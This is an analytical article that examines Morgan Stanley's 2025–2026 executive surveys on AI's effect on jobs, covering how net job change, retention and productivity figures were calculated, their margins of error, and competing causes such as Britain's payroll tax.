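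A job could be counted twice if it falls vacant and the company later abolishes it. If a receptionist leaves in March and the company removes the post from its budget in September, the post is both not backfilled and eliminated, but it should count once. Requiring answers to add up to 100% discourages double counting, although an executive working from separate lists of vacancies and abolished posts might not notice that the same job was on both.

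Redeployment can distort the result in either direction. Suppose a supermarket closes ten checkouts and moves the ten cashiers into newly created jobs packing online orders, so the total number of jobs stays the same. An executive who reports ten positions redeployed will get this right, but one who reports ten eliminated will show a loss of ten, because the cashiers were already employees and don't count as new hires. Now suppose the cashiers instead fill existing packing jobs that ten workers had just left. The supermarket then has ten fewer jobs, but an executive who reports ten positions redeployed will miss the loss. Redeployed positions made up 16% of the answers, more than eliminated positions did.

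The formula also counts a job as eliminated when some of its work moves outside the company. If a firm lets two bookkeepers go, buys accounting software and pays a contractor to do what the software can't, it has eliminated two jobs. Justin Moy, who runs the British mortgage firm EHF Mortgages, told Bloomberg that the rising cost of employing people was pushing smaller businesses towards both AI and outsourcing, according to Insurance Journal. An executive at such a business would have to decide how many of the lost jobs to attribute to AI. The contractor's new job would not appear in the survey unless the contractor's employer also took part, and even then it might count as growth at an unrelated company.

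The formula also can't count a job loss as partly caused by AI, so when AI speeds up a planned cut, the executive can count only all of the jobs or none. For example, a retailer might have planned to close a back office in 2027 and then closed it in 2025 because new AI software made that possible. AI brought the closure forward by two years, but the jobs would have gone anyway.

Jobs that a company never creates, by contrast, are left out of the calculation. A logistics firm might budget for 50 additional planners, then find that its existing team can cope with the help of AI. It has neither eliminated jobs nor left vacated ones unfilled, so the 50 planners aren't counted. This may be one of the more common ways for a growing company to use AI, and omitting it means the published losses understate AI's effect on demand for workers.

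The net job change figure also leaves out reductions in hours. Morgan Stanley reports positions, so cutting a full-time job to three days a week does not change the figure.

### Staff who stayed

Besides the net figure, the bank reports the share of staff that companies retained. Byrd and colleagues calculate this share by adding the positions with no change to those where staff were retrained or redeployed. They report 79% for companies with fewer than 50 employees and 45% for those with 501 to 1,000. Readers can work out the rest from the chart behind these figures.

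| Employees | No change | Retrained | Redeployed | Retained, by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 35% | 34% | 11% | 80% (bank: 79%) |
| 50 to 249 | 22% | 27% | 15% | 64% |
| 250 to 500 | 13% | 19% | 20% | 52% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 6% | 23% | 15% | 44% (bank: 45%) |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 16% | 24% | 16% | 56% |
| Over 10,000 | 9% | 31% | 16% | 56% |

The bank gives a figure of 56% for all companies, but its three parts, 15%, 27% and 16%, add up to 58%. Rounding can't explain the two-point gap, because the smallest unrounded values that round to those three figures add up to 56.5%. Either one of the published numbers is wrong or the bank calculated the total in a way it hasn't described.

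The retention rate is also easy to misunderstand, because new hires lower it if they are counted in the 100%. By that method, a company that kept all 100 of its employees and hired 25 more would have a retention rate of 80%. Companies with 501 to 1,000 employees had a retention rate of 45%, and new hires were 17% of their total, so they would have kept about 54% of their original jobs. They still eliminated or left unfilled almost two in five of their original jobs in a single year. The smallest companies kept close to nine in ten.

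Retraining is the most common answer. Morgan Stanley says that companies had retrained 27% of employees in the past 12 months, which would be about a third of starting jobs. The bank hasn't disclosed what counts as retraining, so the figure could include anything from an hour-long video on writing chatbot prompts to a six-month course that turns a dispatcher into a data analyst. Elsewhere in the note, Byrd and colleagues distinguish between upskilling, where employees learn to use AI in their current job, and reskilling, where they prepare for different work, but the single answer "retrained" could cover both.

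Each position seems to have had only one answer, so someone who took a course and then moved to another department would count as either retrained or redeployed, but not both. The true share of staff who received training could therefore be higher than 27%. It could also be lower, because almost any workforce has had some training that touches on AI, and an executive who wanted to present the company's use of AI in a good light could easily have reported that as retraining.

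The net figure does not count retraining. A company that retrained all its workers and one that changed nothing would both report a net change of zero. Training also does not guarantee that a job will still exist a year later.

### Which jobs went first

Morgan Stanley also split the answers by experience. It found the most lost positions among early-career employees, and reports that in every sector and region, employees with two to ten years of experience were the most likely to be retrained or redeployed.

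Insurance Journal reported cuts in Britain to jobs requiring two to five years of experience, which appears to conflict with the claim that workers with two to ten years of experience did well. Part of the conflict may arise because a job's requirements can differ from its holder's experience. A job that requires two years may be held by someone with eight, or by a graduate hired in a hurry.

Both results could also be correct as they stand. A group can have both the most job cuts and the most retraining if few of its jobs stay the same. The bank hasn't published the real numbers, so these are invented. Out of 100 British jobs at this level, a company might cut 30, retrain or move the people in 60, and leave 10 unchanged. Out of 100 senior jobs, it might cut 10, retrain or move the people in 20, and leave 70 unchanged. That pattern would make sense if AI had changed the daily work of people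 a few years into their careers but hardly changed the work of their managers.

The public article also leaves open whether early-career jobs were cut at a higher rate than others. It says that the number of lost positions was highest among early-career employees, but that number depends on how many such employees there are. If a supermarket with 600 junior and 400 senior staff cuts a fifth of each group, it loses 120 junior jobs and 80 senior ones, so junior staff account for most of the losses even though everyone faced the same risk. In the stock-market note, the bank's strategists for Asia say that AI affected early-career roles disproportionately, which implies a higher rate as well as a higher number. However, they say this in a passage about Australia and Japan and give no figures.

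The public documents don't report hiring by level of experience. The finding about early-career staff covers only two of the formula's three terms, the jobs eliminated and the jobs not backfilled. Companies that cut junior posts may have hired other juniors, perhaps ones more comfortable with AI, in which case the net loss among junior staff could be small. If they hired only experienced people, it could be much larger than the 4% average. The bank must have the figures if it asked about hiring in the same way as about losses, but no one can yet calculate a net job change for junior workers from what it has published.

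## How company answers became country, sector and size averages

Morgan Stanley has not said publicly how it turned 935 executives' answers into a single average. A company-weighted average counts every company equally, while an employment-weighted average counts each in proportion to its staff and so gives the net share of these companies' combined jobs that disappeared.

An average that counts every company equally can differ widely from the percentage change in total jobs. Suppose a company with 40 employees gains 4% and one with 800 loses 15%, which are the bank's averages for companies of about those sizes. Counting both companies equally gives an average loss of 5.5%. But the small company gains 1.6 jobs and the large one loses 120, so together they lose 118.4 of their 840 jobs, or 14%.

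Some researchers publish both unweighted and weighted averages. Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs at American companies how AI would affect their staff numbers in 2026. The average expected loss was 0.1% when every company counted equally. It rose to 0.4% after the researchers adjusted the mix of sectors and sizes to match the US Census and weighted each company by its employment.

### Results by company size

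Morgan Stanley's public article gives net job changes for only two size bands, but the bank's stock-market note has all six:

| Employees | Net job change |
|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | +4% |
| 50 to 249 | −1% |
| 250 to 500 | −5% |
| 501 to 1,000 | −15% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | −5% |
| Over 10,000 | −5% |

These figures make it unlikely that the headline 4% is employment-weighted. All the bands from 250 employees upwards lost 5% or more, and companies of that size employ nearly everyone in a sample like this. If each band had the same number of companies, with typical sizes of 25, 150, 375, 750, 4,000 and 30,000 employees, the employment-weighted average would be a loss of 5.2%. Companies with fewer than 250 employees would need to account for about 15% of the jobs to bring that down to the published 4%, but in this example they account for 0.5%. The simple mean of the six bands is a loss of 4.5%,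 close enough to 4% for rounding to explain the difference.

The 4% probably describes the average company in the sample, not the average job. Weighting by jobs instead would change the overall figure by only about one percentage point, because the largest companies are close to the average. The difference could be much larger within a country or a sector. In a company-weighted average for German car companies, a parts maker with 60 employees would count as much as a carmaker with 100,000.

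The 4% also doesn't describe the average company in the economy. Most companies are small, and the median company in the sample of Baslandze and colleagues had 118 employees. If 90% of the companies that could have qualified for Morgan Stanley's survey had fewer than 50 employees (an invented share) and the rest lost 5% of their jobs, the average company would have gained about 3%. Most jobs could still have been at shrinking companies.

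The gain at the smallest companies also comes from very few jobs. Suppose the survey reached 150 of them. If 30 had five employees and each hired one more person, while the other 120 stayed the same size, the average gain would be 4%, from a total of 30 new jobs. A single company with 20,000 employees would lose 1,000 jobs if it shrank by 5%.

The 15% loss at companies with 501 to 1,000 employees is the oddest result in the table. Baslandze and colleagues also found that small companies tended to report job gains from AI and large ones job losses, but among the firms in their survey that had invested in AI, losses grew with company size instead of peaking in one band. There is no obvious reason why AI should eliminate a much larger share of jobs at a company with 800 employees than at one with 400 or 4,000. The band may have contained an unusual number of companies from one country or sector,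 and the bank could check this by publishing the band's mix of countries and sectors.

### Results by country and sector

A simple mean of the five country figures is a net loss of 4.2%:

*(−8 − 7 − 4 − 4 + 2) ÷ 5 = −4.2*

This matches the published 4%. If Australia's loss was 2%, the figure in a summary of Anghel's Bloomberg story, the mean is 3.8%, which still rounds to 4%. The bank may therefore have given the five countries equal weight, or interviewed about the same number of executives in each.

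The average would also round to a 4% loss under many unequal splits of interviews between countries. If the other four countries supplied equal numbers, the American share could have been anywhere from about 16% to 29%. But the average cannot have been weighted by the size of each country's workforce. The United States has about as many workers as the other four countries combined, so its 2% gain would count for half the average, and the overall net loss would be only about 2%.

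*Firm Data on AI*, by contrast, specifies that its four-country averages weight each country by its number of responses.

Car companies had the largest net job loss of the five sectors, at 10%, and real estate companies had a net gain of 1%, according to Morgan Stanley's public article. If the sectors counted equally, the other three must have averaged a loss of nearly 4%.

In Europe, Fletcher put the net job loss at 13% for car companies, 3% for transportation and around 6 to 7% for the other sectors. She described transportation as the least affected, so real estate companies in Britain and Germany must have lost more than 3% of their jobs, even though the sector gained jobs overall. If each country supplied the same number of real estate companies, those in the United States, Japan and Australia gained at least 4% on average, and about 6% if the European loss was 6.5%. The same calculation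 for cars gives an average loss of 8% in those three countries.

The European figures also suggest that the sample was unevenly split. Britain and Germany were the only European countries in the survey, so the European sector results and the two national results come from the same interviews. If every country and sector had the same number of interviews, both sets of results should have the same average. The five sectors average a loss of about 7%, but Britain's 8% and Germany's 4% average 6%. Rounding could explain the gap only if nearly every figure was rounded in the direction that widens it. More likely, AlphaWise interviewed more British executives than German ones, or fewer in the car industry than in other sectors.

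### How precise the averages are

Morgan Stanley hasn't published the number of interviews in each group, but rough margins of error for the averages are easy to calculate under three assumptions.

- **Even split.** Each country supplied 187 of the 935 companies, and each sector within a country about 37. The European figures suggest this is only approximately true.
- **Spread of answers.** The standard deviation, which measures how much companies differ from one another, was 25 percentage points. With a bell-shaped spread around a 4% loss, about two-thirds of companies would lie between a 29% loss and a 21% gain. The bank hasn't published the real spread.
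- **Random selection.** The companies were a random sample of those that could have qualified. With an online business survey this is the most doubtful of the three.

The usual 95% margin for an average is 1.96 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of companies. For a country with 187 companies, the margin is ±3.6 points. The margin for the gap between two countries is larger, ±5.1 points, because both averages are uncertain. For all 935 companies, the margin is ±1.6 points, so the overall net loss would lie between about 2.4% and 5.6%. On these assumptions, the finding that the surveyed companies lost jobs on balance is fairly reliable.

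Many of the comparisons between groups are not:

| Comparison | Published gap (points) | Assumed margin (points) | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US | 10 | ±5.1 | Yes |
| Japan and US | 9 | ±5.1 | Yes |
| Germany or Australia and US | 6 | ±5.1 | Narrowly |
| UK and Germany or Australia | 4 | ±5.1 | No |
| Japan and Germany or Australia | 3 | ±5.1 | No |
| UK and Japan | 1 | ±5.1 | No |
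| Cars and real estate, all countries | 11 | ±5.1 | Yes |
| Cars and transportation, Europe | 10 | ±8.0 | Narrowly |
| 501 to 1,000 employees and the next band up | 10 | ±5.5 | Yes |

The American results stand out from the others. Britain ranks last, but its one-point gap with Japan could easily have gone the other way with a different set of companies, and its four-point gap with Germany is also within the margin of error. The headline claim that Britain is losing jobs to AI faster than its peers holds up only in comparison with the United States.

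The 2% job gain at American companies has a margin of error of ±3.6 points, so the true figure could be a loss of more than 1%. The 1% gain in real estate could also be a loss. If each of the six size bands had about 156 companies, small companies' 4% gain is only slightly larger than its margin of error of ±3.9 points.

A different standard deviation would change some of these conclusions. If it were 15 points, the margin for a gap between countries would shrink to ±3 points, and the gap between Britain and Germany would exceed it. If it were 40 points, the margin would be about ±8, and the only country gaps to exceed it would be those between the United States and Britain and between the United States and Japan. Even at 25 points, Australia's gap with the United States would fall within the margin if the Australian loss was 2% rather than 4%.

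Five countries also make ten pairs to compare. With a 95% margin of error, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance when there is no true difference, so differences in the table that barely exceed the margin deserve less confidence than those that exceed it by a lot.

Margins of error account for chance in which companies were sampled, but not for differences in the kinds of companies surveyed in each country. The results by size show how much those differences could matter. If companies of a given size had the same average result in every country, but the share with 501 to 1,000 employees was 20 percentage points higher in the British sample than in the German one, and the share with under 50 was 20 points lower, Britain's average would be 3.8 points worse than Germany's. That is almost the entire published gap. Morgan Stanley could rule this out by publishing the size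 mix in each country, or by recalculating the national averages as if every country had the same mix.

The margins don't cover false answers either. *Firm Data on AI* cites earlier research that found impostors could make up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrowly defined groups, such as senior executives. American respondents to the paper's own survey are unpaid, and staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verify their identities. Morgan Stanley hasn't disclosed whether AlphaWise paid its respondents or how it checked their identities.

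Other survey teams routinely publish the uncertainty ranges missing here. Baslandze and colleagues give a 95% interval for their employment-weighted forecast, a loss of between 0.01% and 0.70%, so readers can see how close the result is to zero. Germany's Institute for Employment Research, IAB (2026), charts the share of German workplaces that use generative AI with a 95% band around each value. A note under the chart explains that if researchers repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the resulting bands would contain the true figure.

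### The 11.5% productivity gain

The bank's other headline figure, an average productivity gain of 11.5%, raises similar questions. In the public article, Morgan Stanley reports that nearly half the companies put their gain from AI at 1% to 10%, about a third at 11% to 20%, and 14% at more than 20%. That leaves roughly one company in 20 with no gain or a loss.

These shares make it possible to check the average. Taking 48% for "nearly half" and 33% for "about a third", and placing each company in the middle of its band, gives:

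*(48% × 5.5) + (33% × 15.5) + (14% × top-band average) = 11.5*

The first two terms add up to about 7.8 points, so the top band must contribute the other 3.7. Its companies would have to report an average gain of about 27%, which is plausible for a band that starts just above 20%, so the mean is consistent with the distribution.

The 14% of companies in the top band account for about a third of the 11.5% mean gain. Slightly more than half of all companies reported a gain of 10% or less, so the typical company's gain was below the mean.

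Morgan Stanley has not disclosed whether its survey used bands or exact figures. If executives chose from bands, the bank had to assign a number to "more than 20%". Baslandze and colleagues set the value of their own open-ended top band five points above its lower limit. The same rule would put Morgan Stanley's top band at 25% and the average at 11.3%. A value of 40% would raise the average to 13.4%.

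Productivity gains varied far less between sectors than job losses did. The Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing charts average gains of 8.2% to 12.3% for the ten industry groups in the October and April interviews. The five highest, from 10.6% to 12.3%, appear to be the October groups. Their simple mean is 11.5%, which is consistent with equal weighting of the sectors, but the averages are so close that moderately unequal weights would give almost the same result. The five lowest have a mean of 9.4%, slightly below the 9.6% that Pound Sterling Live reports for the April interviews. This suggests that the bank averaged companies rather than sectors, at least in April.

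According to the Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal, the average gain in Britain was 11.5%, with almost half of companies reporting more. Fletcher said European firms reported gains of 10 to 11%, below an all-country average of 11.5%. Both can be correct if her range describes Britain and Germany combined, since Germany had the smallest gain of the five countries. But the reporters may have mistaken the all-country average for the British one. Across all five countries, about 47% of companies reported gains above 10%, which is also "almost half".

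### What the productivity gain implies about output

Morgan Stanley calls its measure "net productivity" and has not explained the term publicly. In *Firm Data on AI*, productivity means sales per employee. If the bank's executives had something similar in mind, such as output per worker, and if the two headline figures describe the same companies, then together they imply a change in output:

*1.115 × 0.96 = 1.07*

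The companies would have produced about 7% more because of AI, with 4% fewer people. *Firm Data on AI* calculates output in much the same way, from executives' forecasts of productivity and jobs.

A 7% rise in output is large for one year in industries such as food retail, haulage and hospitals, and the American figure is even harder to believe. Fletcher put the US productivity gain at 10.8%, so with 2% more staff, American companies would have produced 13% more because of AI alone. For Britain, a productivity gain of 11.5% and a job loss of 8% imply only about 3% more output. At car companies, the 10% cut in staff would nearly cancel out any productivity gain of around 11%, leaving output almost unchanged.

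Executives may well have overestimated AI's effect on productivity. Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the answers averaged 1.8%. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and those answers implied a gain of only 0.6%. Changing the values assigned to the answer bands did not close the gap. The researchers suggest that some of the extra revenue had yet to arrive, that sales figures may not reflect improvements in quality, and that executives count smoother workflows and faster work on individual tasks as productivity.

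If Morgan Stanley's respondents overstated their gains by the same factor of three, the true figure would be about 3.8%. Combined with a 4% cut in staff, that would leave output almost unchanged. There is no evidence that the same factor applies to both surveys, but the estimate of output depends heavily on what executives understood by "productivity". A manager whose staff now write reports 11% faster could honestly answer 11%, even if the company sold no more than before.

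Job cuts can also raise productivity by themselves. A company that produces the same amount with 4% fewer people raises output per worker by 4.2%. The reported job losses could therefore account for more than a third of the 11.5% productivity gain.

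## Whether executives can tell which job changes AI caused

An executive who says that AI eliminated 30 jobs is comparing the company's headcount with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The executive may know for certain that an invoicing team is gone and that software now handles the invoices. But even the person who closed the team can only guess whether it would have survived a year of falling orders without the software.

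### No companies without AI

Researchers usually deal with this problem by comparing companies that adopted the technology with similar companies that didn't. Suppose staff numbers fell by 8% at British companies that use AI and by 5% at British companies of the same size and sector that don't. If both groups would have shrunk by the same percentage without AI, then AI accounts for three percentage points of the fall at the companies that use it, and the other five would have happened anyway.

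Morgan Stanley surveyed only companies that had used AI for at least a year, so its public results include no comparison group of companies that don't use AI. The public results also don't include any check of the answers against payroll records.

British vacancies fell 37% for jobs that AI is likely to affect and 26% for all other jobs, according to Insurance Journal, so AI might explain only 11 of the 37 percentage points. Even those 11 points could have another cause, such as software companies having hired too many people during the pandemic.

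### Britain's payroll tax

British employers had reasons other than AI to cut jobs. In late October 2024, the government announced a rise in employers' national insurance contributions, a tax on payrolls, which took effect in April 2025. The survey period began at about the time of the announcement and included the first six months of the increase.

The rate of employer National Insurance rose from 13.8% to 15%, and employers began paying it on earnings above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100. The change should raise about £25.7 billion a year by 2029/30, according to the Decision Maker Panel's *The expected impact of changes in NICs on UK firms* (2025), which is based on the Bank of England's regular survey of finance chiefs. A larger allowance reduced the extra cost for some employers.

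Before that allowance, the yearly bill rose by about £746 (3.7% of pay) for an employee on £20,000 and by about £1,226 (2%) for one on £60,000. The change raised costs proportionally most for employers with many low-paid staff, such as supermarkets and nursing homes, which are both in sectors the survey covered. The main minimum wage also rose by 6.7% that April.

The Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2025) reports that, between August and October 2025, 44% of firms said they had lowered employment because of the tax, 64% had accepted lower profit margins and 37% had raised prices. Firms could choose more than one answer. AlphaWise was interviewing British executives in October, and a retailer that took part in both surveys could honestly have blamed the tax in one and AI in the other for eliminating the same job.

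According to the Decision Maker Panel, employment kept growing by about 2.1% at firms that said they hadn't cut staff over the tax, while growth weakened sharply at firms that said they had. This supports the tax explanation but doesn't prove it, because the groups are based on the firms' own answers, and a firm that was already losing customers may have found it easy to blame the tax.

Labour costs don't fully explain the British result, since companies in Germany, Japan and Australia, where the British tax didn't apply, lost about the same share of positions before counting new hires. Higher costs fit better with Britain's low hiring. They may also have encouraged companies to replace people with AI. A job lost this way would still exist if either the tax or AI were absent, so there is no correct way to divide the loss between the two.

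### Car sales in Europe

Carmakers need fewer workers when they sell fewer cars, with or without AI, so weak sales could well have contributed to the 13% net job loss at European car companies, as Fletcher suggested. If weak sales explained the whole gap between carmakers and most other European sectors, they would account for six or seven of the 13 percentage points. But this estimate assumes AI had the same effect in every sector, which the survey can't establish.

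An executive in the industry might not be much better at telling which job changes AI caused. Suppose a parts maker loses a tenth of its orders and has to merge two 15-person planning teams into one of 20, which is possible only because new scheduling software lets the smaller team cope. One executive could reasonably report that AI eliminated ten jobs, and another that it eliminated none.

### What the bank concedes

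Morgan Stanley's researchers have acknowledged the problem. Fletcher mentioned Britain's higher labour costs and youth unemployment, then told podcast listeners that "disentangling AI from macro forces remains challenging". In Morgan Stanley's February article, Byrd says it is "too early to definitively say" that AI is one of the main forces behind recent changes in the labour market.

Byrd's caveat doesn't necessarily cast doubt on the 4%. AI could have caused every job loss the executives reported and still have only a minor effect on the five countries' labour markets, because the surveyed companies employ only a fraction of the workforce. Fletcher's remark matters more because she was discussing the 8% itself. She didn't estimate how much of it might have other causes, and the article doesn't repeat her warning.

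### Reasons to give AI too much credit

In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued that companies were exaggerating AI's part in their job cuts. According to Fortune (2026), it suspected some of "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story". Crediting AI makes a company look more modern and better run than admitting to weak demand or overhiring.

Oxford Economics based its case on figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced US job cuts and the reasons employers give. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*, Oxford Economics also compared the AI cuts with the 1.5 to 1.8 million Americans who lose their jobs in a typical month.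 The AI cuts came to about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of that.

These numbers show that employers rarely blamed AI for job cuts in 2025, but not that those who did were wrong. The 0.3% is also misleadingly low, because Challenger counted only about 110,000 cuts a month for all reasons combined. More than nine in ten job losses never appeared in an announcement that gave a reason, and AI's share of those is unknown.

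Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The number of AI cuts was 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, and AI's share rose even faster because employers announced far fewer cuts overall. A count of stated reasons can't show whether AI was replacing more people or employers had become readier to cite it.

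Some cases support the suspicion that executives attribute job cuts to AI that it didn't cause. Jack Dorsey said a smaller team could do more with AI tools as he cut 4,000 jobs at the payments company Block, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026). But Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, told the newspaper that he had seen no compelling evidence that such companies were automating much work, and that many of the cuts were meant to "impress" investors.

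It is less clear whether investors are impressed. Fletcher said that shares in the fifth of European companies cutting staff the most had outperformed those of companies that were hiring more actively. But she didn't separate companies that credited AI from companies that gave other reasons. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper on hostility to AI, cites a study in which shares fell at 56% of companies in the months after they announced staff reductions. Executives might still credit AI if they expect investors to like it.

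This motive is probably weaker in Morgan Stanley's survey than in a press release. The bank has published averages without naming companies, so one executive's answer couldn't move a company's share price. Many of the smallest companies have no outside investors to impress. But an executive who has spent a year telling shareholders that AI made a reorganisation possible may well believe it by the time of the interview.

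Companies can also cut jobs because of what they hope AI will do. Rebecca Hinds, who runs a research institute at the AI company Glean, told ITPro that executives were treating early investment in AI as permission to reduce headcount, often before showing any real productivity gain. An executive who did this would be right to say that AI led to the cuts, but that wouldn't mean AI was doing the work. The company might have to hire again if the tools disappointed.

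### Reasons to give it too little

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it. Employers tick a box if it did and then name the technology, according to The National Law Review. In the first year or so, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley itself among the companies that filed. In December 2026, Giella reported that still no employer had cited AI in a notice.

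AI probably played a part in at least some of these layoffs, since employers across the country were publicly blaming it for tens of thousands. Employers may explain layoffs differently to investors than to a labour department. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb blamed the form, telling Giella that employers needed clear guidance on what counts as an AI layoff and whether they must report it.

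Employers may also play down AI because they fear opposition from their staff or a tax on automation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026). An executive with either fear might also be cautious with an interviewer, though a confidential survey gives less reason for caution than a public filing.

Executives leave out other job changes because they don't know about them. When department heads decide not to ask for an extra analyst because their teams now use a chatbot, the chief executive may never hear about it.

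Executives also can't see how AI use at other companies affects their own. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with offshoring. From 2004 to 2011, American employers carrying out mass layoffs told the government that they had laid off an average of 11,000 workers a year because they were moving work abroad. Economists who later compared industries linked competition from Chinese imports to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. A furniture maker that closed because its customers had switched to Chinese tables wouldn't have reported any offshored jobs, because it hadn't moved any work abroad. The two figures measure different things, so the sevenfold gap isn't an error rate, but it shows that truthful answers can leave out many job losses.

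### What executives know

Despite these problems, executives can supply information that official records lack. Payroll statistics count jobs but don't record why an employer added or removed them. An executive who approved cutting a job may remember the meeting, the budget and the alternative that the company rejected. That alternative, which no database contains, is the closest available evidence of what the company would have done without AI.

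Layoff counts also miss posts that companies leave unfilled, because companies issue no public notice or announcement for Challenger to count. These posts made up about half of the survey's job losses. A payroll record would show only that someone had left.

Executives don't always choose the flattering explanation. Some British finance chiefs told the Bank of England that they had lowered employment because of a tax rise, which wouldn't have made them look innovative. The Bank had asked about that specific cost and offered several possible responses, which probably made it easier to answer candidly than a general question about AI would.

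### Tests against employment records

No published study appears to have compared executives' estimates of jobs lost to AI with payroll records from the same companies. The closest research combines companies' reports that they use AI, which are easier to get right, with separate data on changes in their staff numbers.

In *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) linked a government survey of about 4,000 Danish firms to monthly employment registers from 2018 to 2025. They compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that had never adopted it, after allowing for each firm's growth trend before 2023. Two years later, employment at the adopters was about 8% below its earlier trend. The gap was largest among workers under 30 and the highly educated, and it came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving.

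The match with Britain's 8% is a coincidence. The Danish figure covers two years and measures how far staff numbers were below trend, not how far they fell. Suppose a firm with 100 employees had been on course for 110 and reached 101. It would be nine employees, or 8%, below trend, but its managers might well say AI hadn't eliminated any jobs, because they would see that the firm had one more employee than before.

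The study can't completely rule out other causes. Danish adopters were already larger and more productive than other firms, and a fast-growing firm may slow down with or without AI. But the result held when the researchers reweighted the other firms to resemble the adopters more closely, and the estimated gap grew to about 14%.

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, identified AI adopters from what managers tell investors. They had an AI model search the transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls for evidence that a company was using or investing in AI, and counted a company as an adopter after two quarters in a row with such evidence. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters than at the matched companies,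 with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points.

That is a modest effect compared with a 4% loss in 12 months, and it may not all be due to AI. Rice and Guerrini warn that a company could start talking about AI just as it begins a restructuring it had planned for other reasons. Their data would then contain the same exaggeration that Oxford Economics suspected.

American spending data suggest the opposite. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked payments for AI tools to workforce records for 21,559 firms. The firms that spent the most on AI increased their staff by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Light spenders showed no significant change. Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data, employs two of the three researchers, and its customers may not be typical. A business that expects to grow also has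 more reason to invest in new tools.

The results vary so widely that neither the surveyed companies' net loss nor the American gain is implausible. None of the three studies shows whether an executive who attributes 11% of job eliminations to AI is right, or whether the true share is, for example, 3% or 20%.

### Data that would separate AI from other causes

The most useful addition to the survey would be a second group of executives, from companies that don't use AI but have the same mix of countries, sectors and sizes. Both groups would report their total staff at the start and end of the period. British companies in both groups would have paid the higher tax, and car companies in both would have faced weak sales. Any difference in staff changes between the groups would therefore be better evidence of AI's effect than the executives' own views of what caused their job changes.

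Payroll records would make the comparison more reliable, especially if they went back several years before each company adopted AI. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that US employers file wage records every quarter, which the Census Bureau uses to link workers to employers. Respondents may not object to having their survey answers linked to such records. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports that nearly all the German tax advisers who were asked agreed to have their answers connected to outside data.

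Records by occupation would help to separate the effects of AI from those of the British tax rise. At a supermarket chain, the higher tax affected low-paid shop staff most, while the AI tools of 2025 were better suited to office work. Job losses would point towards AI if they were concentrated among buyers and accounts clerks, and towards labour costs if they were among shelf stackers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar American payroll study, which found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in sales.

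For car companies, the essential figures are orders and production. If two parts makers had each lost a tenth of their orders and only one used AI, the difference in their job losses would be better evidence of AI's effect than either executive's explanation.

A better questionnaire would cost much less. AlphaWise could ask how many of the eliminated jobs the company would have cut anyway, and let executives name labour costs, weak demand and AI as causes of the same loss. If it recorded each respondent's employer, Morgan Stanley could also compare the answers from listed companies with the staff numbers in the companies' annual reports. This would reveal errors about the size of the workforce, but not about why jobs were lost.

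## How the results compare with a second round and with other surveys

In April 2026, six months after the first interviews, AlphaWise interviewed 808 more executives in the same five countries, this time in banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services. They reported a net job loss of 5%, close to the first round's 4%. Surveys of executives by other organisations have found that AI had much smaller effects on jobs, and the most thorough of these surveys found almost none.

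### The second round

Morgan Stanley sent the results to clients on 11 May 2026 but, as with the first round, hasn't released the full note publicly. Pound Sterling Live gives the fullest public account of the job figures, and the Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing confirms the number of interviews, the sectors and the countries.

| | First round, October 2025 | Second round, April 2026 |
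|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 935 | 808 |
| Positions eliminated | 11% | 12% |
| Positions not backfilled | 12% | 15% |
| New hires | 18% | 22% |
| Net job change, all countries | −4% | −5% |
| Net job change, UK | −8% | −6% |
| Net job change, Germany | −4% | +1% |
| Average productivity gain | 11.5% | 9.6% |

The second round repeats the method of the first, with online interviews by the same research unit and the same three-part calculation. It doesn't replicate the result, because it covers none of the first round's industry groups, which included supermarkets, hauliers and carmakers. Because the industries and the date changed together, nobody can tell whether the extra percentage point came from the different industries, six more months of AI progress or chance. Chance alone could easily account for it, since the margin of error for the difference between the two overall averages is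 about ±2.4 points, on the assumptions used earlier for the first round.

The similar results make it less likely that the first round's net loss was specific to its five sectors. They provide little evidence about whether executives can judge AI's effect, because if the questionnaire led them to overstate it in October, it would probably do so again in April.

Before counting new hires, companies in the second round reported job losses of 27%, compared with 23% in the first. That fits the economists' exposure index, which ranks work in finance and professional services as more exposed than work in car plants. But hiring was also four percentage points higher in the second round. If some executives counted ordinary staff turnover, industries where people change jobs often would report both more job losses and more hiring, even if AI had no effect.

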